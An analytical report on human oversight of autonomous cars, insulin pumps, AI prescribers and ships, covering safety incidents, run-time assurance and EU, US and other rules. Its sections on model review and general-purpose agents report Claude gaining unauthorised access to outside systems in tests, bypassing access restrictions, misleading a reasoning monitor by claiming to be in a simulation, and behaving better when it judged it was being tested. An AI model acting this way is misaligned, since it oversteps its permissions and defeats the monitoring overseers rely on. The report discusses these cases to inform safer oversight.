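Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, when they met with officials. They played a video of the crash but didn't mention the dragging, and a poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing it, according to a review by lawyers Cruise hired. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned of it from another government agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024, Cruise admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's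 robotaxis the same year.

The company under investigation usually has the best cameras at the scene, so a crash-reporting system depends heavily on the company's honesty. Regulators could reduce that dependence by requiring the company to submit the full recording after any serious injury.

### School buses and closed roads

Crash reports miss dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. NHTSA began investigating Waymo's behaviour around school buses in October 2025 because of one media report from Atlanta (NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*). Austin's school district soon reported more cases. Five of them happened in November, after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem (The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026)). The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up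 and dropping off children, but Waymo continued to operate.

Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December and said it had finished updating them all the month before. Most of the incidents known to NHTSA happened after that update. The agency therefore opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the remedy was adequate, according to Coglianese (2026) in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

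Schools in Austin have recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six, while Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). The lack of citations is some evidence of improvement, though the period includes the summer holidays. The original fault was in software that the whole fleet shared, so cars in different cities could make the same mistake. In the January incident, however, the car stopped correctly and one agent sent it on.

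Waymo has had similar trouble with closed roads. In June 2026 it recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November California barred its cars from the state's freeways after three had entered construction zones on separate occasions and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. The state called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

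Days later Waymo issued two recalls of its entire fleet of 4,488 cars, one because the cars entered closed freeway lanes and one because they failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Rivers, 2026, in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo had found 11 entries into closed lanes and had no final fix, so it kept the cars off freeways (Hale, 2026, in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem. But its comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so its good record on other roads can't show how dangerous these errors were.

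Shrinking the operating domain takes effect faster than a software fix and doesn't require anyone to understand the fault first. It could also have been used for school buses, by keeping the cars away from bus routes for a few hours each school day.

### When the whole fleet needs help at once

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm this. So many cars sent requests at once that staff answered late, and stationary cars blocked traffic. Waymo suspended its service. It said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, so the software could usually handle them. It also said it would change when the cars send these requests.

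Each request was reasonable, but together they overwhelmed the staff because one event had affected hundreds of cars in the same hour. If 70 agents each took 30 seconds over a request, they would need about seven minutes to answer 1,000 requests that arrived together, even if no car elsewhere needed them. A staffing ratio that works on an ordinary day can therefore fail in an emergency. Companies could test for this by simulating a city-wide power cut, and could design the cars to clear the junction before they wait for an answer.

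Stalled cars also obstruct emergency crews. In July 2026 federal officials told developers to stop their vehicles interfering with police, fire engines and ambulances (Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*). NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, pointed out that emergency crews don't bring extra people to move the cars (Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026)). Waymo has a team in the United States to deal with emergency services, but a firefighter who has to explain the situation by phone still loses time. The delay could kill a patient who was never near the car, and a crash rate wouldn't include that death.

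### How federal rules are changing

NHTSA is removing some requirements written for human drivers and planning new ones for software. In June 2026 it proposed to drop the requirement for a manual brake pedal in vehicles that no human is meant to drive. These vehicles would still have to stop within the same distance, and cars with manual controls would keep their pedals (Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026)). A police officer can't drive a stalled car out of the way if it has no controls, so the change would make the demand about emergency crews more urgent.

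The stopping-distance test shows whether a car can brake, but not whether its software will brake for a child. A separate planned rule (RIN 2127-AM99) would cover driving performance. Morrison told Bloomberg that NHTSA would first ask for comments on which "behavioral competencies" a car needs and then develop tests for them, and that it aimed to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The national strategy of 3 September 2026, which doesn't bind manufacturers, promises "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency", along with fewer regulatory barriers and more consistent rules (U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*).

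Tests would give the United States a minimum standard of driving that software must meet before it carries passengers, which the country now lacks. Britain has already put such a standard into law. The tests would need to vary, or developers could tune their cars to pass them. Testing the car alone would also miss problems with remote assistance, such as the agent's wrong answer in Austin and the queue of requests in San Francisco. No federal standard covers remote assistance. In March Markey announced plans for a bill that would set rules on remote staff's location, qualifications and connection delays.

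Another bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would require developers to prepare a safety case for their driving systems. Waymo already writes its own, so the requirement would matter most for Waymo if someone outside the company had to examine the safety case. In early December 2026, neither the brake-pedal change nor the performance rule appeared to be final, and Congress did not appear to have passed either bill. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

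## Can software supervise the system?

A remote agent can answer a question from one driverless taxi, but nobody could approve every steering movement of 3,000 cars, or all 288 dosing decisions an insulin pump makes in a day if it recalculates every five minutes. Other software can do some of this checking, such as a few lines of code that enforce a fixed limit, or a second AI model that reviews the first one's decisions. Engineers can prove that the code works, but it catches only errors that someone wrote a rule for. Although a second model can look for almost any kind of error, nobody can prove that it will find them.

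### A simple limit around a complex controller

In the classical design, a complex controller runs the system while a monitor checks the controller's next action. If a limit is close, a simple, verified backup controller takes over. This arrangement, called the Simplex architecture, is a form of run-time assurance, which means enforcing safety while the system operates. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, count the fighter jets' Auto GCAS as an example, with the human pilot as the complex controller.

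The monitor has to act before the system reaches the limit. A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, but no backup can save it. One common check is whether the backup could still prevent harm if the main controller kept control for one more interval. For a car approaching an obstacle at a steady speed v, with checks every t seconds and brakes that slow it at a rate b, the backup needs a distance of at least

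v × t + v² / 2b.

At 72 km/h (20 metres per second), a car needs 27 metres to stop if the supervising software checks ten times a second and brakes hard at 8 metres per second squared. The car travels up to 2 metres between checks and 25 metres while braking. Until the software has to brake, the main controller can drive in any way its developers choose.

The proof covers only the monitor and the backup, so it gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers needn't repeat it after each update to that controller. This is an advantage for learned systems, whose safety record applies only to the version that produced it. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller, because run-time assurance is meant to add to that confidence, not replace it.

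The guarantee also depends on how accurately the engineers have described the world. On ice, the same car might slow at only 2 metres per second squared and need 102 metres to stop. A monitor that assumed a dry road would act far too late, even though its proof contained no mistake. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds that the guarantee holds only if the backup and the switching software run correctly.

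Sometimes the backup is too complex to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace that verification. In its simulations, neural networks controlled groups of F-16s without a collision, even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

### A pump with a maximum dose

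*Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes each insulin dose but can't send commands to the pump. A fixed safety layer estimates how much earlier insulin is still active in the body and cuts any dose that would take the total above the patient's limit. It also blocks extra doses when glucose is already fairly low and falling fast, for example below 100 mg/dL and dropping by more than 2 mg/dL a minute.

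Suppose a patient's limit is 6 units of active insulin:

| Insulin still active | Glucose | Model proposes | Pump delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | High | 3 units | 3 units |
| 4 units | High | 5 units | 2 units |
| 4 units | High | 50 units | 2 units |
| 2 units | 90 mg/dL and falling fast | 3 units | None |

An insulin pump's limit has to work before delivery, because no one can remove the insulin afterward. Unlike a car's backup, which can brake, the pump's backup can only stop adding more insulin.

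An insulin pump can also limit how far a learned model's dosing departs from a simple formula's over time. *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a neural network anticipates meals while a simple formula calculates a dose from current readings. Over a long enough period, any correct method should deliver about the same total, so the system lets the network give insulin earlier than the formula would, but not much more of it. The software compares their totals over the past three hours and allows the network to exceed the formula by at most three hours' worth of background insulin.

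For someone who needs 0.8 units an hour, that allowance is 2.4 units. A faulty network that added a harmless-looking 0.1 units every five minutes would use it up in two hours, and the software would then hold it back. If the network expected a meal that never came, the body's own glucose production would gradually use up the extra insulin, though Venugopalan and colleagues concede that the patient's glucose might still go low in the meantime. Seven people have used the system, enough to show that it can run outside a laboratory but far too few to reveal rare harms.

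### What engineers can prove

The limit on active insulin is simple enough to prove in a few lines. Call the limit C, the insulin still active a, and the proposed dose p. The pump delivers

d = min(p, C − a), or nothing if that is below zero.

As long as a starts at or below C, the total a + d can't exceed C, because d is never larger than C − a. This is true whether p is 3 units, 50 units or the result of a bug. Testing a million values of p wouldn't prove that the limit holds for all of them.

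A neural network is also arithmetic, and researchers have proved some properties of some networks. But Hobbs and colleagues note that the networks' complexity often rules out rigorous guarantees. It is also hard to specify what to prove. "Active insulin stays below 6 units" is a precise claim, but nobody has a formula for the right dose for a given person on a given night. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) therefore treats verified limits as a practical complement to testing while complete verification of realistic learned systems is out of reach.

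Even ordinary software can be too long to verify easily. The core dosing function of one open-source insulin system has 1,192 lines and 90 branches. Venugopalan and colleagues replaced it with 25 lines of verified code.

AI is now making proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its Claude model proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, work that used to take experts years. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Google DeepMind to verify security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging protocol. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a computer checked. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines that define what the code should do and how the processor behaves. Neither project involved a medical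 device, but a pump manufacturer could use the same methods to verify much more than a 25-line core.

When proofs take less work to produce, people still have to choose what to prove. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), a blog post from a company that sells verification, describes an AI tool that received the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45. The tool restricted x to whole numbers when it translated the claim into formal language. No whole number makes 3ˣ equal 5, so the condition can never be met and the false claim becomes provable.

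The proof for the pump has its own weakness, because it assumes that the pump correctly calculates how much insulin is active. A patient who also injects insulin with a pen and doesn't record it will have more in their body than the software has counted. The total could then exceed 6 units without contradicting anything the engineers proved.

### Permitted but wrong

*Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* overstates the safety of the pump by calling it "impervious to isolated LLM hallucinations" (the language model's fabrications). The safety layer cuts a proposed 50 units to 2, but even 2 units may be too much for someone who is about to go for a run. A maximum dose also doesn't protect a patient who gets too little insulin, which can kill within days. Lowering the maximum makes overdoses less likely but leaves more people with high glucose after a large meal.

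Many prescribing errors break no rule about drugs or doses. One example is renewing apixaban at its usual dose for a patient who has started bleeding. A rule could require a question about bleeding, as Utah's regulators proposed, but someone has to think of each such rule in advance.

More ambitious checks predict the consequences of a decision. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that static rules often miss the delayed danger of insulin stacking, in which doses accumulate before earlier ones have taken full effect. The paper's software predicts the patient's glucose after each possible dose and penalizes any dose that might take it too low. To allow for prediction errors, it uses a stricter threshold than the clinical limit of 70 mg/dL. This can catch doses that a fixed maximum would let through, but the check depends on a learned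 model of the patient, so engineers can no longer prove that it prevents low glucose.

### Models that review other models

A language model can look for errors that nobody has written a rule for. It could read an AI prescriber's conversation with a patient, compare it with the medical record and flag a renewal that seems unwise. It could do this for every case, whereas a doctor might check only a 5% sample.

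The clinical evidence on whether software can supervise the system is mostly indirect. In the primary care trial, experts approved about 92% of the language model's outputs, but this figure doesn't measure the share of errors the model caught. Doctors did better with a traffic light based on three models' ratings of ChatGPT's advice, but they also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy, which may explain some of the improvement. Neither result shows how many dangerous decisions a model would miss if it reviewed another model by itself.

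Evidence from software is more direct but not very reassuring. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which language models judged formal specifications written by other models and missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

Anthropic has used model-based review on a large scale. In 2026 it found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during security tests that were supposed to be offline. An AI agent carried out the first search and missed some of the relevant records. Anthropic then screened about 481 million records automatically and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. At one minute per record, a person would need more than 75 years of full-time work to review that many. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious, but this is weak evidence that there were no others unless someone has measured how much the review misses.

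Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught three of the incidents. One type, which reads the acting model's written reasoning, would have missed the incident that worried the company most. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which misled the monitor. When separate copies of the same model saw the results of its actions one at a time, without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. This suggests that a model reviewing prescriptions should see the patient's answers and test results before the prescribing model's justification, or perhaps not see the justification at all.

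### When two checkers miss the same errors

A hospital might add a second checker in the hope of catching errors that the first one misses. Suppose a system makes 1,000 errors and each checker misses 10% of them. The first checker misses 100. If the two checkers' misses are independent, the second catches 90 of those, so together they miss 10 errors, or 1%.

If half of each checker's misses have a common cause, such as a test result absent from the record they both read, both will miss the same 50 errors. Each also misses 50 of the other 950, and they will have about three of these in common by chance. In total, both checkers miss about 53 of the 1,000 errors, or 5.3%.

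| Share of each checker's misses with a common cause | Errors that both miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| A quarter | 31 |
| Half | 53 |
| All | 100 |

A third checker with the same weakness would only reduce the missed errors from 53 to about 50, because it would miss the same 50 as the others.

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that duplicating a system leaves it exposed to faults the copies share, which are common in learned components. Using different methods or kinds of sensor reduces these shared faults. For an AI prescriber, a second model from another company may help, but if both models read the same incomplete record, a fresh blood test would probably help more. A hospital can measure how often two checkers miss the same error by giving them the same cases with known errors and counting those that both miss. Multiplying their separate miss rates would give this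 joint rate only if the misses were independent.

### General-purpose models as decision-makers

An insulin controller's only output is a dose, so engineers can limit everything it does. A general-purpose model working as an agent may also be able to search the web, fill in forms, run programs and send messages. A maximum dose wouldn't stop it from contacting the wrong patient or opening a record it had no permission to see.

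Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions by Claude in the company's own tests and work. In some cases it worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. In another, it submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. None of the reported cases involved treating patients, but a prescribing agent that worked around a missing permission in the same way could do harm even if every prescription it wrote was correct.

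Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This limits what a model can reach, whatever it tries to do. A hospital could similarly limit an agent to one patient's record at a time and a single way to propose a prescription, with no general web access or messaging. Such limits are easier to verify than the model's behaviour, but they remove some of the flexibility that makes a general-purpose model useful.

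Testing is also less reliable, because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Retinal screening software has no comparable way to tell a trial from clinical use. In simulated scenarios, Anthropic had Claude first judge whether the situation was a test or real, and Claude behaved better when it said it was a test.

This weakens the evidence from trials and trial runs. The 3/n rule holds only if the tested cases are a fair sample of later ones. If a model behaves better under test, 3,000 clean test cases don't show that its rate of serious harm in use is below 1 in 1,000. The Singapore Consensus's idea of earned autonomy has the same problem if an agent earns it under conditions it can recognise as a test. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks before release did not lead it to expect misbehaviour as severe as that in the security tests. Developers can make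 tests more realistic, but they also need to monitor real use and keep the most important limits outside the model.

### The work that remains for people

Someone has to choose the limits that software enforces. Software can enforce a limit of 6 units of active insulin, but a clinician has to decide whether 6 is right for the patient and change it if the patient's needs change. Sharma and Pursiainen cite international guidance on safeguarding equipment that uses AI with safety functions that don't. In critical infrastructure, they would accept greater autonomy only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time.

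People also have to investigate alarms, and most alarms may be false. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, of which 50 are wrong, and a model reviewing them flags 90% of the wrong ones and 2% of the right ones. A human would then have to check 244 decisions, made up of 45 real errors and 199 false alarms. That is far less work than checking all 10,000, but about four in five of the flagged decisions would be correct, and a tired reviewer might start to dismiss the alarms.

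Software can detect some problems that it can't fix. The insulin system that Venugopalan and colleagues built compares the patient's actual glucose with the level expected from the insulin delivered so far. A large mismatch may mean there is a serious problem, but the software can't replace a leaking tube or give sugar to an unconscious patient.

Reviewers should also sometimes check where no alarm was raised. Anthropic found the gap in its first search while gathering records for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

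Finally, someone needs the authority to stop the system, and the service needs a way to carry on without it. A pump can return to a preset dose, but a clinic that switches off its AI prescriber has to find clinicians for the patients who relied on it. If the clinic no longer employs enough clinicians, its managers may hesitate to stop the system until they are sure it is doing harm.

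## What do current rules require of human oversight?

Few laws require a person to approve every decision that a medical or transport system makes. The European Union's main AI law requires that someone be able to step in. US medical device law focuses on whether the product is safe for its stated use. Some states and countries reserve particular decisions for people. Some of the most important rules have not taken effect yet.

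### What an overseer must be able to do in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

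- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Suppose a hospital ward uses AI to control insulin infusions. A nurse would need to know that the software can't count insulin that someone else has injected. The nurse would also need to be able to recognise an implausible reading, refuse a dose, and stop the software in a way that leaves the patient on a safe preset rate.

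The nurse would not have to approve each dose. Article 14 requires approval for one kind of system, AI that identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces. A deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for police and border control. There is no similar rule for doses, scans or prescriptions. For those, oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a human on the loop can be enough.

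### What counts as "effective"?

Article 14 doesn't settle whether a deployer can take the human out of the loop. Suppose a clinic screens people with software that reads retinal photographs, and a nurse has the authority to overrule any result but never looks at the photographs. The clinic complies on a lenient reading, because the nurse can intervene, but not on a stricter one, because nothing would ever prompt the nurse to do so.

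Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reads Article 14 as requiring that a human be able to override the system, whether or not one is present. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, notes that regulators can't easily verify this ability. An inspector can check that a hospital appointed and trained an overseer, but not whether the overseer would notice a wrong dose at 3 a.m. Bauer also reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person can't actually overturn its output.

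The duty on automation bias is especially hard to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on developers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A hospital that gives a radiologist ten seconds per scan may contribute more to the bias than the developer does. Awareness is also a modest goal, since people can know about automation bias and still not notice it in themselves, as the clinicians in the knee experiment showed.

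Technical standards could make the requirement more precise. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) noted that standards for compliance testing were still being developed. A draft on human oversight was open for public comment until 7 October 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to set the share of missed bleeds that a radiologist should catch. A regulator could ask hospitals to plant known errors and report how many their overseers found, but Article 14 does not set such a test or a pass mark.

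### What hospitals and other deployers must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* lists separate duties for deployers. They must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, they must stop using it and inform the developer and the authorities. They must also report serious incidents immediately.

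Article 26's requirement for authority and support is useful because it covers overseers' working conditions as well as their knowledge. A junior nurse who can press the stop button but expects a reprimand for doing so arguably lacks the required authority. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act, kept the stricter requirement for overseers of high-risk systems but weakened a more general duty to train staff. Organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI but needn't guarantee any particular level.

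Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. For retinal screening, six months would be too short, because a clinic could delete the record of a missed case before the patient's next annual screening.

Article 26 has other gaps in medicine. Deployers must tell people when a high-risk system helps make a decision about them, but only for uses listed in the Act, such as sorting emergency calls. This duty doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices, although other laws may require hospitals to tell patients. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for personal purposes, so someone who wears an insulin pump at home has none of Article 26's duties. That is reasonable, but it may mean that nobody has them.

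### The position after the Digital Omnibus

Articles 14 and 26 are law but do not yet bind anyone. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products. The standards and the national authorities were not ready, so the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus and in force since 27 July 2026, postponed both dates.

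| AI system | When the oversight duties apply |
|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as sorting emergency calls | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk medical devices, such as AI that controls an infusion pump | From 2 August 2028 |
| AI used for safety in machinery, such as an industrial robot | Through the EU's machinery rules, by 2 August 2028 |
| AI used for safety in cars and aircraft | No fixed date; only through vehicle and aviation rules |

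Older products may be exempt for much longer. If a developer lawfully sells a single unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A scanner launched in July 2028 could therefore remain outside Article 14 for years, and the private hospitals that use it would have no duties under Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities, however, have to comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption spares developers from redesigning existing products, but it also gives them a reason to put off a major safety improvement if it would end the exemption.

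Medical devices must already meet the EU's Medical Device Regulation. *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports a lawyer's view that the AI Act will add duties for roughly Class IIa devices and above, which need an independent assessor's approval. These include software that diagnoses disease from scans and AI that controls a surgical robot. Simple devices that manufacturers certify themselves are not high-risk under the Act.

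The Omnibus allows the European Commission to limit some of the AI Act's duties where medical device law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. The duties it may limit include Article 14, which requires human oversight, but not Article 26. However, the Medical Device Regulation contains no requirement for human oversight, as Hogan Lovells' *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices* points out, so the Commission would struggle to justify removing Article 14 entirely.

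Another Commission proposal, from December 2025, could change much more by taking medical devices out of the AI Act's direct scope. The high-risk requirements would then apply to devices only if the Commission specifically added them, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. MedTech Europe, an industry association, reports that the Omnibus negotiations left devices under both the AI Act and device law, but it now calls the revision of device law "the critical vehicle" for its unresolved concerns. The European Parliament's public health committee has largely kept the December proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. If the proposal becomes law in its original form, whether medical AI needs human oversight will depend on a later Commission decision.

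The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, limits decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. When such a decision relies on health data, the regulation normally requires either the patient's explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. Patients who consent can still ask for a human to intervene. Lawyers could disagree about whether "screen again in 12 months" is significant enough to count.

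### How the FDA separates advice from decisions

The FDA has no general rule like Article 14. It asks whether software is a medical device and, if so, whether it is safe and effective for its stated use. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that Congress removed some decision-support software from the FDA's authority in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. To be excluded, the software must make its recommendations to a health professional and enable that professional to review the basis for them independently.

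A program might advise a doctor to order a kidney test for a patient on apixaban, and display the relevant guideline and the date of the last test. The program may not be a device, because the doctor can check the reasoning. If it gave only an unexplained risk score, it probably would be one. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, however clearly the software shows the basis for its results. It also doesn't cover software that makes the decision without a professional, because nobody is there to review the basis for it.

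In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its approach to software that gives a doctor one specific answer instead of several options. Under the 2022 guidance, such software generally counted as a device. Under the new guidance, the agency generally won't enforce the device rules against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This is practical, since adding a second option just to satisfy a regulator wouldn't help anyone. But the exemption depends on whether a doctor could check the software's reasoning, and many busy doctors won't. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations did little to protect clinicians from a biased model.

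Urgent decisions are harder to fit into the exemption because, as the FDA has reasoned, a professional who must act at once has no time to review the basis for a recommendation. Taking the available time into account is sensible, and it results in the regulator giving the most scrutiny to the software that people check least.

The FDA can authorise software that is a device for use without a clinician, as it did with IDx-DR. By June 2026 the agency had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to the Congressional Research Service, but apparently none that used generative AI. Developers can also ask the FDA to approve a plan that describes what they will modify in future and how they will test it. Once the plan is approved, they can make those changes without a new application. This suits software that changes often, but the agency has to judge the plan before anyone knows how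 the modified version will perform.

### Why Utah can't waive federal law

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug only if "a practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug" has prescribed it. The states decide who gets a licence. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* explains that Utah's agreements can temporarily waive or adapt state laws on licensing, scope of practice and prescribing by telehealth.

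The US Constitution gives federal law priority over conflicting state law, so these agreements can't excuse anyone from a federal requirement. Utah also did not license Doctronic's software as a practitioner. Doctronic can argue that the software doesn't need a license because every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name. That argument is strong while a doctor reviews each renewal beforehand, but it would be weaker in the later phases.

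Doctronic's software may also be a medical device. It questions patients directly, so the exemption for advice to professionals doesn't obviously cover it. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. This lets the pilot continue, but the law hasn't changed, and the agency could still intervene after an accident or a change of government. Controlled substances, which Utah left out of the pilots, would raise a further problem because their prescribers also need a federal registration.

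The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill introduced by Representative David Schweikert, would allow AI to qualify as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs. The AI would need both state authorisation and FDA approval, clearance or authorisation. The bill went to a House committee in January 2025 and appears to have gone no further. An earlier version failed in the previous Congress, and this one will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

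### Decisions that only people may make

Illinois, California and China have each reserved certain health decisions for people, but they give AI different amounts of room.

| Place | What AI may do | What is reserved for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, therapy | Administrative work; draft a treatment plan | Talking with clients as a therapist; approving the plan |
| California, health insurance | Help to review requests for care | Denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity |
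| China, online medicine | Support the doctor | Seeing the patient and writing the prescription |

Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. Licensed therapists there may use AI for notes and scheduling, and may use an AI-drafted treatment plan once they have reviewed and approved it. AI can't make therapeutic decisions independently or conduct therapy with a client, even if a therapist reads the transcript later. Violations can cost up to $10,000 each. The ban covers only services offered as therapy, so people can still confide in a general-purpose chatbot.

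California's law, in force since January 2025, applies to insurers that use AI to decide whether care is medically necessary. Only a physician or another qualified professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Insurers can apparently still approve care automatically. The difference makes sense because a wrong denial can harm the patient, while a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money. For renewals of a drug like apixaban, though, a wrong approval can be deadly, as can a wrong refusal.

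China's 2022 rules on online medical care forbid AI from replacing a doctor, require the treating doctor to write the prescription personally, and ban using AI to generate prescriptions automatically. Read strictly, the rules would prohibit even the first phase of Utah's pilot, in which a doctor approves a renewal that the AI has recommended. A looser reading would allow AI to suggest a drug as long as the doctor made the choice, but an inspector might find it hard to tell from the records whether the doctor had done so.

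American states may face pressure to drop such rules. An executive order of December 2025 directs federal agencies to look for ways to challenge state AI laws that conflict with national policy. Sheppard Mullin notes that the order doesn't repeal the states' authority over medical practice, and that Utah's experiment may fit the federal government's aims. Laws that restrict AI, like those of Illinois and California, seem more likely to be challenged.

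### A master for ships without a crew

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has been writing a code for cargo ships that can sail under remote control or by themselves. The groups preparing it agreed that every such ship should have a human master, however autonomous it is. The master may be on shore if nobody is on board and the ship's technology allows it, but must have the means to intervene when necessary. The IMO scheduled a voluntary code for adoption in May 2026 and plans for a mandatory version to take effect on 1 January 2032.

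Being able to intervene is more useful on a ship than in a car, because there is usually more time to do it. Two ships six nautical miles apart, approaching each other at a combined speed of 30 knots, take 12 minutes to meet. In that time, a master on shore could look at the radar, ask a colleague and still change course. But the master can't intervene if the satellite link fails, so the ship also needs a safe fallback. Stopping is not always safe in a busy channel or a storm.

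Shipping law has long made a vessel's master responsible for it, and the code keeps that rule when the master works from an office. The rule would work less well if one person were master of many ships, because a storm or a communications failure could produce the same kind of queue that overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff in San Francisco.

### Four approaches

These rules take four broad approaches to autonomy. Some laws combine them, as Utah does by starting with approval and planning to withdraw it.

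| Approach | Examples |
|---|---|
| Require approval | California's rule on denials; Illinois's rule on treatment plans; the EU's two-person check on remote identification |
| Require the power to intervene | Article 14; the IMO's code |
| License the system | FDA authorisation of devices; the bill on AI prescribers |
| Forbid autonomy | Illinois's ban on AI therapy; China's ban on AI-generated prescriptions |

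Requiring human approval means someone can stop a mistake before it reaches the patient, and it gives the patient a particular person to question. It works best when there is time to think and the reviewer has information the system lacks. However, it is much easier for a law to require a signature than careful thought. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 claims they denied over two months. Cigna disputed the account, but a decision made at that speed would offer patients very little protection. Even careful reviewers can make a very accurate system less accurate.

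A power to intervene is more practical for systems that make too many decisions for anyone to approve, such as insulin pumps. It lets people deal with situations that neither developers nor lawmakers predicted. But a deployer can satisfy the rule on paper with an overseer who has a stop button and no realistic chance of knowing when to press it. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a critic who says too many people see human oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once a person is watching.

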